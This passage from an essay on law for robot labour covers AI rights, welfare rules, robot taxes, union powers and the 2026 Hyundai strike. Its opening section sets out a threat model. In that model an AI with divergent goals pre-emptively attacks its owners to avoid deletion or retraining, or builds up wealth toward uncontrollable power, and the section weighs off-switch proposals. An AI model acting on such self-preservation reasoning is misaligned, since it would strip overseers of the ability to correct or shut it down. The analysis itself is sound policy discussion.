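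## Proposed rights, guardians, inspections and taxes for robot labour

The judges who rejected the elephants' claims left any change in the law to legislators. A legislature that wanted to limit unpaid robot work could let the machines hold money and sue, give them some of the protections workers have, send in inspectors, or tax the employer. Scholars and politicians have proposed versions of each measure, mostly without humanoids in mind.

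### An AI that trades instead of fighting

The most detailed case for giving machines rights is based on human safety, not the machines' welfare. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully harm them, all of which companies can already do.

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI of roughly human ability that pursues long-term goals, some of which its owner doesn't share. The law treats the AI as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would take the owner's side. An AI that foresees this has a reason to disable its owner first, along with anyone who might help the owner. People who foresee that have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with invented payoffs. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first and the humans'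 second, and a human "attack" includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when both could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with fines wouldn't help, because it already expects deletion. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody to bring a suit.

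Salib and Goldstein's solution is ordinary trade. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without courts, this exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma too, since cheating an honest partner earns 5 and dealing honestly with one earns 3. If the victim can sue, cheating earns only 2, so both sides keep the bargain. A gain of 3 is much less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends trade that could otherwise continue indefinitely, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001.

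The AI would need the other two rights to benefit from its contracts. If it had no property rights, its owner could take whatever it earned, and if it could not sue for harm, the owner could threaten to destroy it unless it worked for nothing. The AI would enforce all three rights itself in the ordinary courts, so it would need no guardian or next friend. Before granting these rights, a state such as Utah would have to repeal or override its ban on AI personhood.

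The result depends more on the AI's patience than Salib and Goldstein allow. Their count ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones. They say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but that is true only if the discounting is mild. If an AI discounts the future by more than 0.06% per exchange, even an endless series of gains of 3 is worth less than an immediate gain of 5,000. With one exchange a day, a yearly risk of about 20% that somebody will replace the AI has the same effect. The right to sue would therefore have to protect the AI from replacement as well as theft.

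Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even patient players will attack if each expects the other to. They therefore want legislators to grant the rights before any AI is dangerous, as a sign of good faith that requires some sacrifice. They also cite evidence from human conflicts. For example, there is less violence between Hindus and Muslims today in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trade.

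### Whether the warehouse robots would qualify

The argument applies only to AI systems that are moderately powerful, have goals that conflict with ours and can plan around people's decisions. A weak system is no threat because people can switch it off. Salib told the podcast host Daniel Filan that nobody worried about GPT-4 fighting back when OpenAI retired it (Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*). A strong enough system would have nothing to fear from people and perhaps nothing to gain from them.

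The ten robots in the invented warehouse don't qualify. Nobody has shown that a Digit has any goals beyond its tasks, and an employee can stop it with a button. The AI that controls the robots might qualify one day, but it could run on a distant server and direct thousands of bodies. Salib and Goldstein think that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. On that view, the program would hold the rights, and the robots would still be property that it uses as equipment. It could charge the warehouse firm for moving totes and pay the maker rent for the bodies.

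Humanoids also affect the argument because trade can keep the peace only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein note that people are still better than machines at most work with complex real-world objects, such as folding laundry, but expect this lead to shrink. Once it does, they rely on comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up by doing a task. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for something more valuable.

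If a humanoid could maintain servers using very little computing power, an AI would no longer have a reason to hire people for that work. If the AI were short of energy rather than computing power, people would compete with it, since they need energy to live. Human work is therefore less certain to keep its value as humanoids become better and cheaper, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if that value is lost.

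### Wealth, ownership and the off-switch

Rights could also make an AI more dangerous. It could save its earnings to buy weapons, influence or more computing power, and eventually become too powerful to need humans. Salib and Goldstein would guard against this by attaching duties to the rights. An AI might have to disclose how it uses its computing power, and the law might forbid it to improve its own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, so they could be much larger than the immediate harm would justify. Salib and Goldstein would also withhold some rights that people have, including those to reproduce and to comprehensive privacy.

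They conclude that rights are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because in their model, conflict is almost certain without rights. At worst, rights would delay a conflict that would have happened anyway. This argument depends on conflict being that likely. If companies can keep moderately powerful systems under control for decades, letting those systems accumulate wealth adds a risk that didn't exist before.

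Some critics fear that an AI with rights would be harder to shut down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) attributes this worry to the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman. Alexander and Simon reply that suspending a system doesn't destroy it, because it can resume later if somebody saves its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and its current state. US law already lets the authorities quarantine people and hold them before trial, and Alexander and Simon think similar rules could justify a compulsory off-switch even for an AI with fundamental rights. If an AI had only a company's rights, they see no conflict between those rights and an off-switch, because governments can dissolve companies.

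This seems enough to protect the stop button on a warehouse robot, which a colleague may need in a hurry. But it is a problem for Salib and Goldstein, since an AI has less reason to rely on rights that a government can cancel. *Against Coercion* (2026) instead proposes that an AI should have inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. The onboard computer in a rented Digit belongs to Agility, so the law would have to take part of the machine from the company that built it.

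Companies may also see no point in building an AI they can't own. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein suggest that developers could receive a share of the AI's earnings. They also compare owning AI with serfdom and slavery, which gave workers little reason to work hard or invent anything. They cite an estimate that Russian industrial output rose by 39 to 86% after serfdom ended. That comparison fits only an AI that wants something for itself, whereas Agility's Digit robots do the same work even though the company keeps the rent.

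If the developer's share were 95%, the AI would have little to work for, and the arrangement would resemble the serfdom it was supposed to replace. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that a company that sets up an AI as its agent will require it to hand over its profits, perhaps by writing this into its original code, so it makes little difference whether the law calls the AI property or an agent. A property right for robots would therefore be useless unless it also bound their makers.

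### The Roman peculium

Under Roman law, a slave was property but could manage a *peculium*, a fund that the master set aside for the slave to do business with. If a deal went wrong, the creditor could claim against the master. *Operational Agency* explains that a master who had ordered the transaction owed the full debt, while one whose slave had managed the fund without orders owed no more than the fund was worth.

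*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a "digital peculium", under which AI agents might have to hold registered capital or insurance against damage they cause. Suppose the maker in the invented case had to set aside $50,000 for each robot, and a falling tote caused an employee $300,000 in losses. She would get $50,000 if the robot had acted outside its instructions, but could claim the full $300,000 if the maker had ordered what it did. Her lawyer would therefore want to see the instructions, and the maker would have a reason to keep them vague.

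Injured people and unpaid creditors would enforce the system, and a regulator would check that the money was in the fund. An AI could evade the system by copying itself under a new identity, much as dishonest traders abandon one company and start another. This would be harder for a humanoid than for software alone, because a regulator can tie the fund to the serial number of its body, which costs money to copy.

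The peculium offers a robot weak protection. In Roman law the fund still belonged to the master, who could take it back, though some slaves bought their freedom with what they had saved. Chesterman quotes a description of it as a "proto-limited liability company" and objects that long-discarded slave law is a poor foundation for a modern rule. The arrangement also seems to have been unstable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes how Roman slaves took over more and more business while their legal position stayed vague. Under early Roman law nobody could sue the slaves themselves, which caused trouble for owners who wanted to delegate their affairs to them.

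Compulsory insurance would serve most of the purposes of a peculium, as it would those of electronic personhood, and it need not limit what the victim can recover. A peculium would serve a further purpose only if the robot may eventually keep the money.

### Rest and retirement, as for working animals

Some philosophers want labour rights for animals, even though animals can't sign contracts. In *Labour Rights for Animals* (2016), the British political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that dogs, horses and other working animals should have protections that human workers have, including rest, safe conditions and retirement. *Animal Labour* (2020), a collection edited by Charlotte Blattner, Kendra Coulter and Will Kymlicka, examines whether treating animals as workers would improve their lives or merely make their use look respectable. These rights require other people to arrange the work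 decently, whether or not the worker understands them.

One small precedent dates from 2013, when Nottinghamshire Police in England began paying up to £500 a year towards each retired police dog's medical bills for the first three years of its retirement.

A legislature could adapt the rules on rest and care for working animals by adding similar duties towards robots to its workplace safety law. Labour inspectors, who already visit warehouses, would enforce them. But an animal needs rest and care because its body tires, hurts and ages, and a robot's body differs in all three respects.

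| Protection | Working dog | Robot that feels nothing | Robot that can suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Relieves fatigue | Does nothing for the robot | Helps if the work itself is unpleasant |
| Safe conditions | Prevent injury and pain | Protect the owner's property and people nearby | Prevent pain, if damage hurts |
| Retirement | Care in old age | No purpose | Storage or continued running, depending on what the robot values |

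Requiring rest for a robot that works 18 hours a day is hard to justify for the robot's own sake. Nothing suggests that the eighteenth hour is worse for Atlas than the first. Even a sentient robot might not tire, and if it rested by being switched off, it might not experience the rest. A rule against whatever caused the suffering, such as a damage signal that the robot experienced as pain, would help it more than shorter hours would.

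Requiring safe conditions makes more sense, because the same rule can protect people. A load limit that keeps a robot's arm from failing also keeps totes from falling on the four remaining employees. Retiring a robot would mean keeping its program, since a worn-out body can be replaced. Storing a copy costs far less than feeding an old horse, but it is uncertain whether the program has interests or would benefit from being stored.

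A right to refuse work is harder to transfer from animals to robots. Blattner's chapter in *Animal Labour* emphasises animals' freedom to decide whether to work, and a dog that lies down in its harness shows fairly clearly that it does not want to work. A robot that stops in an aisle has probably just failed to recognise something, and if it did refuse, its maker could train it not to.

The best objection to protecting robots that can't suffer is that the law would be looking after nobody. Protections for robots that can suffer are politically weak, because people would give something up for them and get little in return. Salib and Goldstein point to factory farming, which is legal and common although the animals can suffer. They also use their game to show how fragile such protections are when the machine is powerful. Rights that rule out only the worst treatment might leave an obedient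 AI with a payoff of 1,500 and the people exploiting it with 3,500. The AI would then obey, because attacking would earn it only 1,000. But if a successful surprise attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is no longer enough to satisfy both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to keep obeying and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone.

The point about politics applies to present warehouse robots, but the second half of that argument doesn't, because they aren't choosing between obedience and revolt. The most likely answer to the political point is to choose protections that people want for themselves, such as a cap on robots' hours. Nobody would want a retirement fund for robots in that way, except perhaps the companies that sold the storage.

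### Inspectors, guardians and a scientific committee

A welfare statute would leave robots as property and put duties on the people who use them. Alexander and colleagues, who favour personhood for some future AI systems, accept that treating AI as an object helps hold manufacturers and others who profit from it accountable. The duty could be modelled on England's *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, which applies to anyone responsible for an animal, even temporarily, and also treats the owner as responsible. A robot law with the same wording would bind both the warehouse firm that rents the ten robots and the maker that owns them.

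US law already requires rest for one kind of property, livestock. Since 1873 Congress has limited how long railways may keep animals confined in transit, and the current law generally requires carriers to unload them after 28 hours for food, water and at least five hours' rest. The animals have no legal claim of their own, and the Attorney General sues the carrier for a civil penalty of $100 to $500 per violation.

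A $500 fine for each day of overwork would deter robot owners only if inspectors caught them on almost half of those days, and no inspectorate visits that often. On the Korean figures for Atlas, assuming no supervision costs, an 18-hour day saves about 125 million won a year more than an 8-hour day, or roughly $230 a day for each robot. Instead of relying on visits, inspectors could demand the robots' activity logs, which would show every hour worked, provided that the maker couldn't edit them. The logs would also show when a person abroad had taken control, so inspectors would find the hidden operators too.

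An inspector protects robots in general, but a guardian could speak for one robot in a particular case. From 1992 to 2010, the Swiss canton of Zurich had an official lawyer for animals in cruelty prosecutions. In 2010, about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to create a similar post in every canton, and Zurich abolished its own. Since 2016, Connecticut courts have been able to appoint volunteer lawyers or law students as advocates in cruelty cases involving dogs or cats.

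A public guardian for robots could work in the same way, or could be a permanent office like that of the Whanganui River's guardians. Either way, it would need independence, a duty to act, money, and access to software and training records. In the hypothetical warehouse, the guardian would investigate why the ten robots' shifts were so long and whether anything in their programming was at risk of suffering. Today, it would almost certainly find no such risk and close the case.

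Scientists would have to judge whether robots have any interests for inspectors or guardians to protect. Britain has a standing body for the equivalent question about animals, the Animal Sentience Committee, created by the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*. It reports on whether ministers have paid proper attention to the effects of their policies on animals' welfare. The responsible minister must respond to each report in Parliament within three months, but doesn't have to agree with it. The committee has no power over employers, so a similar committee for robots could criticise the government's policy on warehouse work but couldn't make a company shorten its robots' shifts.

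Parliament's method for deciding which animals to include is the more useful precedent. In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed more than 300 studies of octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The team used eight criteria, including whether an animal has pain receptors, whether it protects an injury and whether it will give something up to get a painkiller. The evidence was strong for some groups and thin for others, but Parliament brought all cephalopods and decapods under the Act without waiting for a settled theory of consciousness. Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation, but not robots, because robots aren't animals.

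Several of those criteria would not show that a machine can feel. An engineer can program a robot to guard a damaged arm, and the human writing used to train an AI contains many descriptions of pain. A system can therefore reproduce the behaviour we use as evidence of feeling without having any feelings, which Birch himself calls the gaming problem. Salib and Goldstein go further, arguing that basing rights on sentience may be unworkable and that lawmakers should look only at how an AI responds to incentives.

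That goes too far for a welfare law, because ignoring suffering would defeat the law's purpose. A committee could give less weight to a robot's speech and behaviour and more to how its software works and how its maker trained it. Before deciding whether any robot might be sentient, it could also recommend easy precautions, such as keeping training records or banning signals designed to work like pain. A public finding that no present humanoid is a candidate for sentience would also be useful, because employers and unions could rely on it until the evidence changed.

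### Taxing the employer instead of paying the robot

A robot tax charges whoever profits from automated work. The money goes to the public, and the robot gets none of it. Tax authorities would enforce the tax, which is a considerable advantage over every other proposal here, because they already have auditors, penalties and access to company accounts. Nobody has to prove that a robot is sentient or that a particular worker lost her job to it.

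Bill Gates gave the best-known version of the argument in February 2017. He said that a factory worker who earns $50,000 pays tax on that income, so a robot that does the same job should be taxed at a similar level. Employers and employees together pay 15.3% of most US wages towards Social Security and Medicare. If the sixteen people who lost their warehouse jobs had each earned $50,000, the two programmes would lose about $122,000 a year, at least until those workers found other jobs.

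Economists mostly defend a smaller tax, for narrower reasons. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles model an economy in which robots replace people in routine jobs and make non-routine workers more productive. A government could help routine workers by raising income tax on everybody better paid, but that discourages work. Taxing robots narrows the wage gap directly but makes production less efficient. They find that this trade-off is worthwhile only while today's routine workers, who can no longer retrain, are still in the labour force. Once those workers have retired, the best robot tax is zero, because younger people can choose other occupations from the start.

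In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning use estimates of how industrial robots have affected American wages to calculate an optimal tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. For an Atlas at 200 million won, the top rate comes to 7.4 million won. A robot working 18 hours a day without supervision would save that much in about 13 days, so the tax would hardly slow the adoption of humanoids if they worked as their makers hope. On the warehouse's ten robots, at Digit's list price of $200,000 each, the top rate would raise $74,000, well under one year of the lost payroll taxes.

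In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the United States taxes labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. Employers therefore have a reason to automate even when a machine is no better than a person. Their preferred remedy is to tax capital more and labour less, which they estimate would raise employment by about 4%. Their second choice, if lawmakers can't change the general rates, is a tax on automating tasks that people still do comparatively well. Humanoids in 2026 do such tasks. A rented Digit loses money on a single shift, so even a modest tax could affect an employer's decision where the profit is doubtful, though not where it is high.

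Governments have been reluctant to tax robots. In the February 2017 resolution that raised the idea of electronic persons, the European Parliament refused to back a levy on robot owners to support and retrain displaced workers. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who had drafted the report, regretted that her colleagues had ignored the effects on jobs. The International Federation of Robotics had argued that a tax would damage competitiveness and employment.

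Later that year, South Korea reduced a tax break for automation, a change often inaccurately called the first robot tax. Companies had been able to deduct 3 to 7% of their investment in automation equipment from their tax bills, depending on their size, and the government cut the rate by up to two percentage points. On a 200-million-won Atlas, a two-point cut would add 4 million won to a company's tax bill, even less than a tax at Costinot and Werning's top rate. The change was easy to enforce because companies have to apply for the credit.

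The United States has moved the other way. A tax law passed in July 2025 permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. Employers can also deduct wages immediately, but they owe payroll tax on wages and none on robots. Three months later, a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate labour committee, released by Senator Bernie Sanders, called for a robot tax on large companies, with the money going to workers harmed by AI. That use of the money matters a great deal to the sixteen, because they would have no guarantee of benefiting if the tax went into general revenue.

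The hardest practical objection to a robot tax is that robots are hard to define for tax purposes. A levy on humanoids would miss the ordinary industrial robots that factories install by the hundred thousand, as well as software that replaces office workers. If the law defined humanoids by their legs, manufacturers would switch to wheels to avoid the tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's preferred reform avoids the problem by treating all equipment alike, but it would therefore discourage employers from replacing people with humanoids no more than from replacing them with conveyor belts.

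Teleoperation makes the definition even harder. A legislature might reasonably exempt machines under human control because someone is still paid to do the work. The maker in the hypothetical warehouse could then claim the exemption for machines run by its operators abroad, who earn little and pay no payroll tax in the warehouse's country. To prevent that, the tax would have to depend on whether the employer pays wages in the country where the robot works, not on whether a person controls it.

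## Powers of unions and works councils over the introduction of humanoids

A robot tax charges employers for using humanoids but leaves them free to introduce them. Employees' representatives can sometimes intervene while the employer is still planning. Their powers depend on the country and on their contracts. Some can only demand information, others can delay the introduction of humanoids or make it more expensive, and a few have something close to a veto.

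### Cameras and compensation in Germany

German employees can elect a works council, a body that represents everyone at a workplace in dealings with the employer. Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains that a workplace needs at least five employees to have a council, but the law doesn't require one. The Works Constitution Act, published in English by the Federal Ministry of Justice, gives the council several powers that matter when an employer plans to use humanoids.

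| Matter | What the works council can do | Who decides if the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for new equipment or AI | Demand information and consultation in good time | The employer |
| Devices that monitor employees | Withhold consent | A conciliation committee |
| Measures to prevent accidents | Withhold consent | A conciliation committee |
| Retraining, if employees' skills no longer suffice | Help to decide on the programme | A conciliation committee |
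| Moving an employee to another job | Refuse consent on certain grounds | The labour court |
| Compensation for major changes | Negotiate a "social plan" | A conciliation committee |

The conciliation committee has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, who votes only to break a tie. The employer pays for it. The Act also treats an outside expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI, so the employer can't dispute the need for one.

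The council can probably best delay a humanoid by withholding consent to monitoring devices. The Act covers devices "designed to monitor" behaviour or performance, but Germany's Federal Labour Court has long held that a device need only be capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A humanoid navigates with cameras, so it will usually film the people working near it. If an employer puts the robots to work without consent, the council can ask a labour court to stop their use. The employer can end the deadlock by taking the dispute to the conciliation committee, whose decision replaces the missing agreement. The committee is much more likely to restrict what the employer does with the recordings than to ban the robot.

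In companies with more than twenty employees, the employer must also consult the council about changes that could seriously disadvantage the staff, such as "entirely new work methods". The two sides discuss whether and how to make the change, and the committee can mediate but can't impose a decision. It can, however, impose a social plan that compensates employees for lost income, as long as the cost doesn't endanger the company or the remaining jobs. An employer that goes ahead without trying to reach an agreement must compensate employees who lose their jobs or money as a result. Regional labour courts disagree about whether they can also order the employer to wait.

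A dismissal is void if the employer didn't consult the works council first. If the council objects because the employee could retrain for another job, and she challenges the dismissal in court, the employer must normally keep her on until the case ends.

Under German law, a works council can therefore delay the introduction of humanoids and soften its effects, but can't prevent it permanently. The council also can't call a strike, because the Works Constitution Act forbids industrial action between a council and an employer. A union can strike for a collective agreement, a binding contract between an employer and a union. The Federal Labour Court ruled in 2007 that a union may even strike for expensive severance terms, so a union could make replacing people with humanoids cost more than it saves.

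Most of these rules would not apply to the hypothetical warehouse if it were in Germany and the twenty people were the firm's whole staff. The duty to consult on major changes starts at twenty-one employees. Sixteen workers left when their temporary contracts ran out, so the firm didn't dismiss anyone. The remaining four can't elect a works council because that requires five employees, and the ten robots don't count as employees.

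### What US employers have to bargain over

In the United States, employees have a say only if they have a union, and fewer than one in ten in the private sector do. The National Labor Relations Act requires the employer to bargain with the union in good faith over wages, hours and other terms of employment. The Supreme Court has never settled whether those terms include a decision to automate. In *Fibreboard* (1964), it held that a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's, but three justices added that investing in labour-saving machinery was a matter for management. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the court ruled that a company could close part of its business without bargaining over the decision, and expressly left open whether the same was true of automation.

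Even if an employer needn't bargain over the decision to introduce humanoids, it must bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, retraining and transfers. Once the talks reach a genuine deadlock, it can carry out its plan. If it never offered to discuss the effects, the National Labor Relations Board usually orders limited back pay, with a minimum of two weeks' wages. An employer that expects to save a year's wages on every job it replaces might think this is a small amount. The duty mostly reduces the harm to workers, and it delays the robots only if the employer takes the talks seriously.

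*Fibreboard* could be more useful to unions against rented humanoids than against other machines. A union at the invented warehouse could argue that the firm has given its members' work to the subcontractor's operators, as in *Fibreboard*, rather than merely buying a machine. The firm would reply that it is renting equipment and that the operators do only a small part of the work. The more often the operators intervene, the stronger the union's argument. The union would first have to find out about the operators' work, but the Act generally requires an employer to give a union the information it needs for bargaining.

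### Strikes over management decisions in South Korea

South Korean law now gives unions more freedom to oppose a decision to introduce robots. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Robot adoption to see rough road ahead* (2026) explains that this decision was traditionally up to management unless a collective agreement covered it. The "Yellow Envelope" law, in force since March 2026, widened the lawful grounds for a strike to include management decisions that affect working conditions. It also limits claims for damages against strikers.

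Park Ji-soon, a law professor at Korea University, told a newspaper that a union can now strike against robots if it believes they affect working conditions, and can also strike for job guarantees in its contract. The labour ministry's guidelines are a little narrower, supporting bargaining over job security when a decision such as a merger or sale is reasonably likely to lead to layoffs or reassignments.

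The law doesn't let unions veto the introduction of robots, so a strike keeps robots out only if the employer gives in. Korean law bars employers from hiring substitutes during a lawful strike, but the attorney Lee Kwang-sun thinks they may be able to use robots instead, or run the robots they already have for longer. If he is right, a factory with enough humanoids could keep working through a strike. A Korean union would then have the most leverage before the robots arrive, although their effect on its members' jobs is hardest to predict at that stage.

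### Dismissals justified by AI in China

Chinese law protects individual employees after the employer has decided to automate. An employer may dismiss someone, with notice and severance pay, if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform and the two can't agree on new terms. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company had relied on this rule to dismiss a map-data collector after it switched to AI. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an outside event it couldn't have foreseen, so it couldn't pass the risk on to its employee. A court in Hangzhou also ruled for an employee who lost his job after AI took over his work and he refused a much lower-paid position.

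Both cases involved software, but the reasoning applies equally to humanoids, because a company chooses whether to buy them. Employees enforce the rule themselves, first through arbitration and then in court. They can ask for their job back or for compensation at twice the normal severance rate.

China's Labour Contract Law limits this protection by permitting mass layoffs after a major technological innovation, if the employer has first tried changing people's contracts and then consults the staff or union and reports to the authorities. A company that replaces one person with a robot may therefore have more legal trouble than one that replaces fifty, though the law doesn't prevent either from introducing robots.

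### Safety rules for machines that can fall over

Among these safeguards, only safety law can keep a humanoid out of a workplace regardless of what the employer wants. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent assessment of machines whose safety functions rely on certain kinds of machine learning. National authorities can order a manufacturer to withdraw or recall a dangerous machine. Employees and unions can report a danger, but the authorities decide whether to act, and a ban lasts only until the manufacturer fixes the problem. The rules do not stop an employer from replacing workers with robots that meet the safety requirements.

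The law will change partway through Schaeffler's first rollout of humanoids in Germany. Robots the manufacturer puts on the market before 20 January can stay in use under the old directive, but later ones must meet the new rules.

Walking robots pose a problem that ordinary safety standards were not designed to handle. Cutting the power is the usual way to make an industrial robot safe in an emergency, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting it may drop a heavy machine onto the person who pressed the button. An international working group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. Such standards are usually voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows one recognised under EU law, its machine is presumed safe. Manufacturers can also avoid the problem by using wheels. TimesLIVE reports that Schaeffler's supplier, Humanoid, is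 buying joint motors for wheeled models.

industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, fears that other EU changes will weaken protection. Its main complaint is that machinery no longer counts automatically as high-risk under the AI Act. This affects more than safety checks, because the Act makes employers inform workers' representatives before they use a high-risk system at work. A humanoid might still count as high-risk if its software also assigned tasks to people or judged their performance. An employer that used the robot only to carry boxes would have a good argument that it owed nobody this notice, although in Germany the works council would still have its own right to be consulted.

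### The Hyundai dispute of 2026

The dispute at Hyundai is the main test so far of whether a union can control the arrival of humanoids. ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company's Korean union warned of "employment shocks" in an internal letter and said that no robot would enter the workplace without an agreement. The union was also worried about work moving abroad. According to Lee, it blamed lower output in Korea on Hyundai's new plant in Georgia, which is due to grow from 300,000 vehicles a year to 500,000 by 2028.

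Hyundai's collective agreement backed up the union's January statement. It obliges the company to tell the union as soon as it plans to introduce new machines or technology. The two sides must then form a job security committee to discuss the plan and reach a resolution. An anonymous labour attorney told Korea JoongAng Daily that this requirement probably covers robots, and that the need for a resolution could let the union block their introduction. The union later said it was only asking for the discussions the agreement requires.

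In June, the union's members voted to authorise a strike. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, puts support at 92%, and Lee at more than 86% of about 40,000 members. The higher figure probably counts only those who voted. The union's demands included guaranteed employment and working conditions in connection with AI, and a bonus of 30% of the previous year's net profit, which would have come to more than 3 trillion won. From 13 July, workers left their shifts two hours early, and on 21 August they held their first full-day strike in ten years. They struck for 60 hours in all, which stopped production for 120 hours because the plants run two shifts.

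Sources disagree on whether this strike was over robots. The Wall Street Journal called it the car industry's first factory stoppage over humanoids, according to an Ars Technica report copied on chat.macaw.me. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) also presents opposition to Atlas as the cause. According to *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (Darth Sahara, 2026), Hyundai denied this, saying that the union wanted higher pay, bigger bonuses and later retirement, and that the possible use of robots in Korea was not part of the talks.

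The order of events suggests that the strikes were mostly about money. 이 reports in *'기본급 7만9000원' 거부한 현대차 노조…미래사업 협의체는 합의* that by 2 July, eleven days before the first stoppage, the two sides had provisionally agreed to consult each other on new businesses that affect jobs, including AI and robots, but were still far apart on pay. Hyundai's denial was still too sweeping, because the union had included AI in its demands and the final agreement covers it. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* lists physical AI and robotics among the key issues that delayed a deal.

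The two sides reached that deal on 25 August. The table compares it with the union's demands, using the terms reported in Korea JoongAng Daily and in BusinessToday's *Hyundai Motors Reach Tentative Agreement With Union After First Full Strike* (2026).

| Union's demand | Agreement |
|---|---|
| No robot without the union's agreement | No new veto, but Hyundai will share information about new technology |
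| Guaranteed jobs and conditions in connection with AI | Talks on employment when Hyundai rolls out new businesses, and 500 new production workers by 2028 |
| A bonus of 30% of net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Later retirement | Yes, if the law changes |
| Reinstatement of members dismissed over illegal activities | No |

The union did much better on pay than on robots. It estimated the package at 40.84 million won (about $29,000) for each member, or roughly 1.6 trillion won in total. Paying 500 new workers the average salary would cost 50 billion won a year, about a thirtieth of that total. The pay rise also makes robots slightly more attractive. *현대차 임협 잠정합의…성과금 400%+1270만원·기본급 10만원 인상* (허, 2026) reports that the increase in base pay is worth 6 million won a year to each worker. A robot doing the work of two and a quarter people would therefore save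 Hyundai another 13.5 million won a year.

The 500 jobs are a real gain, but they don't guarantee anyone else's job. None of the reported terms fixes the size of the workforce, so Hyundai could hire 500 people and still end up with a smaller workforce as older workers retire. *현대차 노사, '성과급 400%+1270만원' 잠정합의* (이) reports that the company is also rebuilding two of its Korean production sites and expects to redeploy many people as a result. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the hires as a compromise between automation and job security. That seems fair, though the union got a small, definite number of jobs in return for accepting, in general terms, that Hyundai needs robots.

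The promise to share information is hard to enforce because the reported terms include no deadline, no penalty and no procedure if the talks on employment fail. The older clause gives the union more power because it provides for a committee and requires a resolution, and nothing in the reported terms replaces it. The two sides are due to return to collective bargaining in 2027, a year before Atlas starts work in Georgia. Keeping the older clause in those negotiations could matter more to Korean workers than anything they won by striking.

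The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) reports that 61.55% of voters approved the agreement. The 2023 deal had less support, at 58.8%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement*, so the newer result doesn't show unusual anger about robots. In 2023 the union also accepted hypercasting, a new technology for casting large car parts.

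Estimates of what the strikes cost Hyundai differ widely. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) gives an industry estimate of 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in lost sales. The same newspaper's other report cites a Hyundai figure of more than 1 trillion won. According to 허, the higher estimate comes from multiplying the hours lost by hourly output and the average price of a car. That works out at about 43 million won a car, which is plausible. The lower figure is given without a method, so it may be an earlier count. Both figures measure lost sales rather than lost profit, and Hyundai can build some of the missing cars later.

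Hyundai's sister company Kia reached a deal on the same day without a strike. 홍 (2026) reports in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* that the deal included a separate accord in which both sides promised to respond jointly to industrial change and work towards job security. Kia's union therefore got about as much on robots as Hyundai's did without its members losing any pay, although it may have benefited from the settlement that Hyundai's workers had gone on strike for.

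The dispute doesn't seem to have delayed Atlas. Three weeks after the vote, Lee reported that Hyundai's training centre for the robots in Georgia was fully operational and that the company still planned a large-scale rollout. The Korean union has no say there. Hyundai has said it will discuss any wider use with workers' representatives, but by then the company will have years of experience with Atlas and a factory that can use the robots to build cars while Korean workers are on strike.

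### American docks, Detroit and German test sites

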